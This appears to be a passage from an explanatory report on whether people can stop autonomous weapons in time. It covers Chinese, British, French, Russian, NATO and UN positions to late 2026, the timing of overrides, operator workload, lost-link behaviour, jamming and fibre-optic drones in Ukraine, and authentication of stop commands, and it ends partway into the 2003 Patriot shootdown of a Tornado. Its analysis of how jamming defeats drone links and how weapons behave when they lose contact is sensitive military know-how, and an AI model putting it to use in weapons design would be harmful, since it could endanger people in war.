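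The directive appears unchanged. Just after the war with Iran, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the directive was last updated in 2023. The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 is a separate document, and a larger role for AI in choosing targets does not remove the need for senior review of an autonomous weapon.

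## Where do other governments, NATO and the UN talks draw the line?

Nearly every government that has taken a position on autonomous weapons supports human control, but few official texts require that a person be able to stop the weapon. In the earlier examples, the captain has twenty seconds to veto each shot from her air-defence battery, while the hypothetical desert drone has no radio, so nobody can call it back once it starts searching for missile launchers. A text that permits the drone doesn't require an override, even if it calls for human control.

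Most of the international debate takes place in Geneva, among the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 its members set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

### China

In a working paper for the group in 2018, China listed five marks of the weapons that it thought states should worry about:

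- lethality, meaning enough payload to kill
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task
- "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

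A second Chinese paper, in 2022, called weapons with these five characteristics unacceptable and proposed a ban on them. China is one of the few governments to make the lack of an override part of the definition of a forbidden weapon. But the ban would be very narrow if a weapon had to have all five characteristics. That is the natural reading, since China presents them as the basic characteristics of one class.

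The desert drone has three of the five characteristics: it can kill, it works alone, and nobody can terminate it. It still falls outside the ban, because it attacks only missile launchers inside a set rectangle and its software stays the same throughout the flight. If its designers let it learn in the air, it would have four characteristics and still fall outside the ban. Adding a receiver for a stop command would remove one of these characteristics, even if the enemy could easily jam the receiver. A weapon with all five would be of little use to a competent army, and the law of war already forbids its indiscriminate attacks.

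Banning every weapon that has any one of the marks would not work either, because rifles are lethal and would be banned. A ban on weapons with all of the first three marks would be more useful. It would cover the desert drone and the original Harpy, and it would go much further than China has proposed.

China's 2022 paper sets a far stricter test for acceptable weapons, which must be ones that "can be suspended by human beings at any time". Taken literally, the captain's battery fails this test if its interceptors have no receiver, because nobody can suspend a shot after launch. The desert drone also fails, but the paper doesn't class it as unacceptable, and it leaves open what states should do about weapons that fall between the two categories.

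By the experts' last session, in August and September 2026, China had moved to softer wording. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records China's delegate proposing that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" when states develop these weapons. The delegate pointed out that some small systems deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Automatic deactivation can make a weapon safer, but it is not human override. The phrase "as needed" also lets the developer decide whether the weapon needs any means of stopping it. China also wanted to delete proposed limits on the duration and area of an operation, arguing that different battlefields call for different measures.

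### Britain, France and Russia

The United Kingdom requires human involvement but lets it take place before launch. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". It gives two examples, "some form of real-time human supervision" and control through the limits that people set on how the system operates. The captain's veto is an example of supervision. The desert drone could satisfy the policy through its rectangle, target list and time limit.

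In 2024, the ministry turned the policy's ethical principles into instructions for its staff in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI in defence. One of those principles calls for AI systems to have "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised throughout their lifecycles". Those means could include an abort button, but also testing, training or a limit on where a weapon may fly. British officials therefore have to explain how people control a system, but they may do so without showing that anyone can stop it.

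The British delegate defended this approach at the 2026 session, warning that concentrating on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life could lead states to overlook other forms of governance, according to the United Nations transcript. This argument is persuasive for the desert drone, whose designers and planners make almost every decision that matters, but less so for the captain, who may learn about the ambulance plane only after the designers and planners have finished.

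France divides lethal weapons into fully and partially autonomous ones. In a 2016 paper for the UN talks, it described a fully autonomous weapon as having "absolutely no link (communication or control) with the military chain of command". The French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended in 2021 that France renounce such weapons. It accepted partially autonomous ones, which commanders may assign tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within limits of time, space and mission that the machine may not change by itself.

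The French and American terms are easy to confuse. The desert drone is autonomous under US rules, but a French officer could reasonably call it partially autonomous, because commanders gave it a mission it cannot change. On that reading, a link with the chain of command might consist of orders loaded before take-off. France's policy bars machines from setting their own missions, but it does not clearly require that anyone be able to interrupt a mission.

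Russia accepts the principle of human control but rejects any common rule about how to exercise it. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare for the convention's Review Conference, its delegate said human control was important for compliance with the law of war, but that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. Under this position, Russia could decide for itself whether any of its weapons have an override, and other states would have no agreed standard by which to object.

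### NATO and the Political Declaration

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One of them, governability, says AI applications must allow for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour". NATO's principle is worded much like the Pentagon's "governable" principle, and members apply it through their national policies.

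Two phrases limit how much of an override this requires. "Such as" makes deactivation only an example, so a member could respond to a fault another way, perhaps by moving people out of the area. "Unintended behaviour" is harder to interpret, because the software may be working exactly as its engineers designed it when the captain's battery labels the ambulance plane a drone and counts down. An engineer could argue that this behaviour was intended, even though nobody meant to shoot down an ambulance. A principle meant for malfunctions may therefore not cover the ordinary mistakes for which an operator most needs a veto.

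The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy also covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The first version called on states to engineer their systems with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. By November 2023, after consultations with other governments, the text gave this only as an example, calling for safeguards such as the ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

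The revision also removed a sentence on keeping human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The declaration's supporters could argue that a softer text that many states accept does more good than a strict one with few signatures, but a state that endorses the declaration can still build the desert drone.

### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, has made one of the clearest calls for an override. Its 2021 position is that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

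For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, for example only where no civilians are present. It also called for rules on how people and machines interact, notably to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reports a 2023 joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president. They asked states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban some weapons and limit where, when and for how long armed forces may use the others.

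These proposals would protect the ambulance plane by barring the battery from areas where civilians fly, which would keep it away from the port, or at least out of veto mode. If a commander used it there anyway, the captain would have to be able to intervene in time. The desert drone meets the limits on targets and place but not the requirement for supervision. Its designers would have to add a communications link, which the enemy could jam or trace.

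The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the ban on targeting people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violations, because some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. The paper also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, so a weapon might strike it after it has returned to civilian use. This limit would not protect a plane that software has mistaken for an attack drone, because attack drones are also military by nature.

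According to the UN transcript of the 2026 talks, the ICRC's delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The delegate still insisted that all the measures in the draft, including the one on deactivation, were a minimum. They required only that users be able to do certain things, not that they always do them. A captain with a veto would therefore comply even if she never used it, but she might not comply if she had no veto.

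### How the UN text on stopping a weapon changed

In 2023 the convention's members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a "rolling text" as delegations commented.

The November 2024 version included a ban on using systems without context-appropriate human judgment and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. During 2025 the chair asked delegations whether the law of war always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. As an alternative, he suggested that people might sometimes exercise control more indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

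The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 no longer included the outright ban. It said that context-appropriate human judgment and control "is needed" to comply with the law, and that states "should" ensure it through measures including timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.

Because of the words "and/or", the desert drone would satisfy the measure with just a timer that destroys it after an hour, even though nobody could stop it from attacking a school bus in the fortieth minute. The timer protects people from a lost drone that might otherwise lie armed in a field after the mission, but it does not replace an override during the mission. The draft also failed to specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon, or what counts as timely. An off switch that works within a minute might seem timely to an engineer,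 but on the captain's battery it would be forty seconds too slow to save the ambulance plane.

A draft report followed in July 2026. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's paragraph on human control, which included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The paragraph also limited time, space and the number of engagements, and allowed only a human to change the mission. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

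When the experts met on 31 August, they argued mostly about the sentence on control. The chair's new version of it allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Ireland wanted people to keep the "capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system".

At nine o'clock the captain checks the flight plans, finds no civilian aircraft and switches the battery to automatic fire. At half past nine, air traffic control calls about an ambulance plane. Her judgment at nine might be enough under the chair's wording, but Ireland's wording requires that she still be able to act on the call.

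The United Nations recorded several delegates' objections to Ireland's sentence. Singapore's delegate argued that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Threats to an air-defence system may arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point after which no person can abort the attack, though an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to. Israel's delegate wanted the text to recognise design, mission planning and limits set before use as ways of exercising judgment, and wanted the listed measures to apply only "where appropriate".

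Norway's delegate answered that Ireland's wording didn't call for constant control. If the law requires a person to make a judgment at some moment, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway proposed adding an explicit reference to reassessment when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate said a commander may act carefully and in good faith before an attack, yet be unable to limit what the weapon then does.

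Finland was right that no text can sensibly require an override after the last moment when one is possible, but drafters could require the capacity for one until that moment. Singapore's objection is strong for missiles that arrive within seconds, but many autonomous weapons are slower. The desert drone may search for hours, and it has no override because its designers chose to leave out the radio. A rule could treat the two cases differently, whereas the word "indirectly" may excuse the lack of an override in both.

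The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report contained a requirement of control and human judgment, along with measures for exercising them. Israel and Britain preferred this new word order, "control and human judgment", while Norway and Pakistan had wanted "human judgment and control". Pakistan's delegate feared that separating "human" from "control" would suggest that a machine could control itself.

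Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said Turkey understood the wording to create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and not to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations. Norway had also accepted that constant direct control was unnecessary, but the two countries disagreed about whether people must be able to act on a new judgment after the weapon has started.

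### A definition based on who selects the target

The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon applies whether or not anyone can stop the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the key words, which describe a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained that the test is what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The captain's battery in veto mode therefore appears to count, since it can complete an attack while she does nothing.

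The definition also excludes cases where people have identified a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, but a weapon that chooses among all members of a class still counts as autonomous. The US directive draws a very similar line, and the report likewise leaves the question of stopping a weapon to other provisions.

*EJIL: Talk!* identifies a problem for command systems in the report's definition, which covers components "operating together", whereas an earlier draft required them to be functionally integrated. In a network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, software elsewhere may label it, and a launcher chosen at the last minute may fire. Parts of a command network could then count as components of an autonomous weapon because they might contribute to an attack, and states might have to review them legally as weapons. The wider definition could help with overrides,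 since the best place to correct a wrong label may be far from the launcher, but it also makes it hard for an official to know in advance which parts to examine.

### The November conference and the General Assembly

The experts recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Support for a treaty had grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than seventy states that accepted the text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

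Not all of them were happy with the final report. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still wanted to start negotiating from what remained. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly argued that the report did not fully reflect the experts' progress but gave states enough to begin negotiating.

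The conference met in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. States therefore missed the joint appeal's 2026 deadline, and the convention still has no protocol on autonomous weapons. Existing law applies to these weapons, but no new treaty obliges states to build in an override.

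In the UN General Assembly one state cannot block a majority, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons don't bind its members. Resolution 80/57 reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with the law of war. It also recognises that new technologies might help to protect civilians in some circumstances. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the draft in November 2025, 156 states supported it and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. The resolution encourages the Geneva talks but doesn't set a rule on stopping a weapon. A separate draft resolution at the same session dealt with the risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons.

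The table compares the texts. A self-destruct timer alone does not count as an override.

| Text | Legally binding? | Does it require an override? | Main exceptions or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 working paper | No, a proposal | Yes, "at any time", for acceptable weapons | The ban covers only weapons with all five marks, on the natural reading |
| UK policy of 2022 and JSP 936 | No, but JSP 936 instructs defence staff | Not always | Limits set before use may be enough |
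| French policy | No, a national policy | Not clearly | Orders given before launch may count as a link to command |
| Russia's position | No | No | Each state chooses its own forms of control |
| NATO's governability principle | No, a political commitment | Not always | Deactivation is an example, and only for unintended behaviour |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No | Not always | The same two limits as NATO's principle |
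| ICRC's proposals | No | Yes, through supervision and timely intervention | Bans weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, with or without an override |
| GGE on LAWS rolling text, December 2025 | No, a draft | No | A self-destruct mechanism may be enough |
| UN experts' report, September 2026 | No | Requires control and human judgment | Turkey reads it as requiring no constant direct control |
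| General Assembly resolution 80/57 | No | No | Restates that weapons must comply with the law of war |

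## When can a person stop a weapon in time?

Under the UN experts' draft, people should be able to deactivate a weapon in a "timely" way. Whether they can depends on how long they and their equipment need to stop it, and how long they have.

Stopping a weapon takes five steps. Someone notices that something may be wrong, assesses whether it is, decides to intervene and transmits a command, and the weapon then complies. The time available is the *override window*. It opens when somebody could first notice the error, and it closes at the last moment when stopping the weapon still prevents the harm. An override works only if

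notice + assess + decide + transmit + comply < override window

Suppose the captain's battery first shows the ambulance plane as hostile when the twenty-second countdown begins. Her interceptors have no receivers, so she can't call them off after launch and must act within the countdown. If she needs three seconds to notice the label, two to decide, and one for the signal to reach the launcher and the launcher to respond, she has fourteen left to assess the track. A call to air traffic control takes forty seconds, so she can't finish one in time. The battery shoots down the plane even though the captain, the link and the launcher all worked properly.

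An earlier warning could give the operator far more time than a faster button, which would save her a second at most. The radar picks up the plane thirty kilometres out. If the plane flies at 180 kilometres an hour and the countdown starts when it is ten kilometres away, nearly seven minutes pass in between. If the display flagged the missing transponder as soon as the track appeared, she would have time for several phone calls.

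Average times can make an override look better than it is. A crew that usually needs fifteen seconds, but needs thirty in 10 per cent of cases, will miss a twenty-second window in those cases. Each step can also fail outright. If each of the five steps works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five will work only 77 per cent of the time.

### A ship's gun and a fast missile

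Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, gives its crew almost no time to intervene. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the gun's range as "just a couple of miles" and the speed of fast anti-ship missiles as half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds. Kunstmann's US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) describes such weapons as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

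The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the functions that the gun performs automatically, from search and threat evaluation to firing and ceasing fire. In manual mode, the system recommends a shot and a person fires. A sailor already watching the console might press the button within a second, but would have no time to check whether the software was right. The maker's brochure, General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), gives a firing rate of 3,000 or 4,500 shots a minute, so each second of delay in stopping the gun puts 50 or 75 more rounds in the air.

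The crew's useful decisions come earlier, when they choose whether to switch on automatic fire and keep friendly aircraft away from the ship. But the two-to-four-second figure applies to a missile, and an override is meant to protect something mistaken for one. A helicopter flying at 250 kilometres an hour takes about 46 seconds to cover the same two miles. If the gun fires on it at once, the helicopter's crew don't benefit from that extra time. Designers could set a longer countdown before firing on slower tracks, although this wouldn't help a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship.

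Defences with a longer reach gain only a little time. The National Academies' 2001 report *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* describes the fire-control system of Sea Sparrow, a ship's defensive missile, as "manned only to intervene in automatic process", which means the crew has a veto. The missile takes between 6 and 25 seconds to reach its best intercept range, so the crew may have time to check one doubtful track but not a dozen.

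### A drone that its operator can wave off

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that can circle until its operator finds a target. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300B20 Datasheet* says its smaller model cruises at 101 kilometres an hour, sprints at 161 and can stay in the air for at least twenty minutes. The operator may therefore have several minutes to study a truck before attacking it.

An operator has less time to intervene once the attack begins. From a kilometre away, a Switchblade 300 at sprint speed hits the truck after about 22 seconds. *AeroVironment Switchblade*, an entry in an online directory of US missiles, puts the last chance to cancel an attack at a few seconds before impact. If that means three seconds, an operator who could see children beside the truck from the start has nineteen seconds to cancel. The override works in time because it takes eleven seconds: two to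 notice the children, six to assess the situation, two to decide, and one to transmit the command and have the weapon comply.

If the children instead come out of a doorway five seconds before impact, the operator has two seconds, and the same override fails. A test that places civilians in view from the beginning would miss this failure.

The larger Switchblade 600 flies only slightly faster, at up to 185 kilometres an hour according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2*. According to Seapower's report on the company's announcement, the drone's "wave-off" feature lets operators abort "at any time" if they spot non-combatants too close to the target. That can't be literally true, because the drone needs time to receive the signal and turn.

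An operator who waves off a drone may also be able to try again, which may matter as much as the speed of wave-off. AeroVironment's datasheet *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2026) pairs wave-off with the ability to "recommit" to an attack after breaking it off. People can be more cautious when a mistaken override does little harm. An operator who stops the drone because of a shadow loses perhaps a minute, while the captain who wrongly stops a shot may lose the depot.

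### The point of no return

The last moment to abort an attack, an issue Finland's delegate raised in Geneva, depends on the weapon. For an ordinary artillery shell, it is when the gun fires. The shell may be in the air for a minute, but if the gun crew learn in that time that they aimed at the wrong village, they cannot steer or disarm it.

How late a crew can stop a missile depends on how the missile finds its target. Sea Sparrow follows the reflection of the ship's radar beam off the target, so the crew can cut its guidance by switching off the beam. A missile with its own radar does not need that beam, so the crew can stop it only if it has a receiver and a way to turn aside, disarm or destroy itself. Even then, debris can fall on whatever is below.

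A loitering munition can take orders almost until impact, but its momentum carries it forward, so it needs time to turn away. If it can accelerate sideways at a rate *a*, it takes a time of √(2*d*/*a*) to miss by a distance *d*. At ten metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration due to gravity, missing by 20 metres takes two seconds and missing by 80 metres takes four. A munition with a larger warhead must miss by more, so the stop command must arrive earlier unless it also disarms the warhead.

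Designers could show the last point at which an operator can stop the weapon, as an on-screen countdown or a ring around the target. An operator with one second left should stop assessing and decide whether to abort. Without the display, they may spend that second trying to identify a figure in a doorway.

### One operator, many proposals

This section has so far assumed that each operator has one decision to review. If proposals arrive at an average rate *L*, and each takes an average time *T* to review, the operator's load is *L* × *T*. One person can keep up only when the load is below one. If 20 proposals arrive a minute and each takes 15 seconds to review, the load is 20 × ¼, or 5, so the operator can properly review at most one proposal in five.

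The battery fires on the other four under veto control and lets them pass under consent control. The captain could instead spend three seconds on each proposal, but that might only be enough time to read the label.

A load below one isn't always enough either, because proposals arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random and take equally long to review, the standard queueing formula for the average wait before a review begins is *T* × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load)). At 15 seconds per review, a load of 0.9 gives an average wait of more than a minute. A load of 0.5, or two proposals a minute, reduces it to 7.5 seconds. But the captain's countdown lasts 20 seconds, so she must begin each 15-second review within 5 seconds. If she handles every proposal in order, about four reviews in ten finish too late, even though she is idle half the time.

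Real attacks are less evenly spread than this formula assumes. Molloy, in the Australian Army study *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, cites a Russian claim to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026. Spread evenly over the month, that is about 13 an hour, which one officer could review in just over three minutes. A hundred drones sent against one refinery on one night would overwhelm the same officer.

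Adding people helps, but the load of 5 needs more than five officers, since five would have no slack. The officers must also know who is reviewing which track. Approving a whole formation at once reduces the number of reviews, but one wrong judgment could then cover forty objects. The software could also send only doubtful cases to a person. If one proposal in twenty is doubtful, the load falls from 5 to 0.25. A person would then review tracks that the software classifies as ambiguous, but would not review the ambulance plane if the software misidentified it with high confidence.

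People have raised similar worries about command systems. Kasapoğlu, of the Hudson Institute, describes the drone war in Ukraine as a contest of "kill chains that operate at unprecedented speed". In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough as AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning concerns both the review time *T* and the arrival rate. Faster software does not shorten the time a person needs to check a building against recent photographs, and people may accept its output without checking.

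### What the weapon does when the link fails

An override also needs a working link between the person and the weapon. If the link fails, the weapon does whatever it was programmed to do in that case, and every available setting protects some people but puts others at risk.

| Behaviour | What it protects | What it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | The mission, since the enemy cannot stop it by jamming the link | Anyone near the target whom the operator would have noticed |
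| Hold fire and wait | Civilians and friendly forces near the target | Whatever the weapon defends, and a drone that may run out of power |
| Return to base | The weapon, and people near the target | The launch crew, if the enemy follows it home, and people on its route if it loses its way |
| Self-destruct | The weapon's secrets, and anyone who might later find it armed | People underneath it, and the mission |

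Some weapons are not designed to return after launch. The Switchblade can't be recovered, but *AeroVironment Switchblade* notes that it can self-destruct in the air if its battery is running out and it has found no target.

An enemy with a jammer can trigger whichever behaviour the designers chose for a lost link. If the captain's launcher holds fire when it loses its link, an attacker can protect a wave of drones by jamming the link first. If the launcher keeps firing, the attacker gains nothing from jamming, but the captain can't stop it from firing on an ambulance plane that arrives while the link is down.

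Designers can combine behaviours for when a drone loses contact. It might finish an attack on a tank that its operator has already selected but not select a new target, a restriction the Pentagon's 2012 rule imposed on semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It might also hold if it loses contact five kilometres from the target but continue if it is fifty metres away. By then the operator has had a chance to inspect the target, and a sudden turn might send the drone into something else.

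The weapon also needs a way to detect that it has lost contact. Commonly, the control station sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the weapon treats several missed signals as a broken link. A drone that reacts to one missed signal will abandon attacks when a hill briefly blocks the link. If it waits ten seconds, its operator cannot override it during that time, but the drone still behaves as if it were supervised.

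### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Breaking Defense (March 2025) reported that a manually flown FPV drone crashes into the countryside when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Jamming therefore ended the attack as well as the pilot's ability to stop it.

With onboard *terminal guidance*, the pilot selects a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. If jamming then cuts the link, the attack continues and the pilot can no longer call it off.

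Breaking Defense put this stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres. A soldier in Molloy's study describes shooting at FPV drones that fly at 60 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone covers 100 metres in six seconds and a kilometre in a minute. In that time, people can walk into view, or a driver can abandon the vehicle and try to surrender. If the link works, the pilot may still be able to turn the drone away.

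Such drones were rare at first. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study behind the Breaking Defense report, counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among purchases in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. In June 2025, Stepanenko (2025) was still sceptical in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, though she described both armies as racing to develop drones that could bypass jamming and rely less on operators.

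Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range drones to 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe writes that AI can steer a drone to a precise hit even after its operator loses contact. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, agrees that jamming is driving the change but reports that pilots still fly the drones by hand until the final stretch. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, likewise says the technology can't yet fully replace an operator.

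In NPR's October report *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watches a company called The Fourth Law test its Lupynis drone, whose computer takes control from the pilot for the last 500 metres. The pilot selects an old car that an employee is driving along a dirt road. A red flash shows that the drone has locked on, the pilot lets go of the stick, and the drone flies itself to the car. A member of the test team says that AI drones are hard to jam and that humans select the target.

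The demonstration shows that the drone can follow a moving car after a person has chosen it. One flight in a field cannot show how often the drone would stay on the right car under jamming, in smoke or among similar vehicles. The company's founder made what sounds like a marketing claim when he told NPR that AI can make a user "10,000 times more effective".

The best-known performance figures also need care. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and cuts the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The study draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in good results. It describes the change as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a rise from 20 per cent but not from 10. Some improvement is easy to believe, since a drone that survives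 jamming should hit more often than one that crashes, but its size is less certain. The hit rate doesn't measure how many drones hit something the pilot would have spared.

CSIS also reports that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions and that people still decide whether to attack. Even so, when a drone has terminal guidance, the operator makes that decision before lock-on and can reverse it afterwards only while the link to the drone holds.

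*Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* (UNITED24 Media) reports that jamming over Kyiv blocks long-range Shahed drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio control, but autonomous ones still get through. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Geran drones, the Russian version of the Shahed, can now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain. Both accounts rely on the same Ukrainian adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov. Picture-based navigation doesn't by itself remove a human override, because it replaces satellite signals, which carry no orders from an operator. A drone flying to fixed coordinates without a control link was already impossible to recall.

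Ukraine also uses fibre-optic drones, which let a pilot keep control despite jamming. They unwind a thin cable as they fly, and the pilot's commands travel through it, so there is no radio signal to lose. The pilot can steer away until the drone's momentum makes it too late. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

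Cable limits a drone's range and speed. *Drone shortages and severed links* (Ukrainska Pravda, January 2026) gave a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres and reported that some soldiers still couldn't get enough of these drones. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian drones reaching 65. Her interviewees say that the spool is heavy and the cable catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly, which gives soldiers time to shoot the drones down. If the cable snaps, the pilot still loses the link.

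The National Guard's figure still weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to give up human override. Ukrainian units have often kept the override at short range by changing the link between pilot and drone. The claim is stronger for drones that attack convoys 150 miles away, or that arrive in numbers that would need hundreds of pilots.

### Protecting the stop command

An enemy can jam the override channel so that the operator's commands don't get through, or imitate the operator and send false ones. A false command could make an air defense battery stand down just before a raid, or make a drone treat a target as approved when nobody has approved it. An override can therefore give the enemy another way to interfere, which is a serious reason to leave it out of some weapons.

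Molloy's interviewees recall that anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch an older analogue drone's video and work out where the drone was going. Digital links that jump between frequencies made this much harder. AeroVironment advertises its *Switchblade 300 Block 20* as having a frequency-hopping link that supports 256-bit encryption.

Frequency hopping makes a link harder to jam, and encryption hides what it carries. The weapon must also authenticate each command, which means checking who sent it. In a typical scheme, the operator's station and the weapon share a secret key, which the station uses to compute a code for each message. The weapon recalculates the code and rejects the message if the two don't match. A counter or time stamp lets the weapon reject a genuine "stop" command that an enemy has recorded and replayed later. If each weapon has its own key, an enemy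 who captures one weapon can't use its key to command the others.

Authentication can't help a message that never arrives, so designers must still decide what a drone does when it hears nothing. One approach is to make permission expire, so that the drone continues only while it receives fresh, authenticated messages allowing it to, and holds or turns away when they stop. The enemy can't forge permission, which protects bystanders, but can reliably stop every attack by jamming. An armed force that expects heavy jamming will be tempted to let permission last longer, perhaps until impact once the operator has confirmed the target.

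Designers can also set different rules for different commands, for example by letting any authorised operator stop a weapon but requiring two people to approve a new target. With an attack drone, a mistaken stop usually means a missed target, while a mistaken approval may kill people. The balance is less clear for air defence, where a mistaken stop can also lead to deaths.

Security checks take time too. If the captain must log in again or find a second officer before the launcher accepts her command, sending it may use up the seconds she saved by noticing the error early. Keys also limit who can send the command. An officer in an allied battery may recognise the ambulance plane first, but can only phone the captain unless her launcher accepts that officer's key.

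## Do people override AI when they should?

Even with a working link and enough time, an operator can let a wrong machine decision stand or override a correct one. People show *automation bias* when they accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and *algorithm aversion* when they prefer their own judgment even though the machine is more reliable. There is evidence of both from accidents and experiments.

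### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), it has a semi-automatic mode, which is a form of consent control, and an automatic mode, which is a form of veto control. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step.

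Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display marked the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

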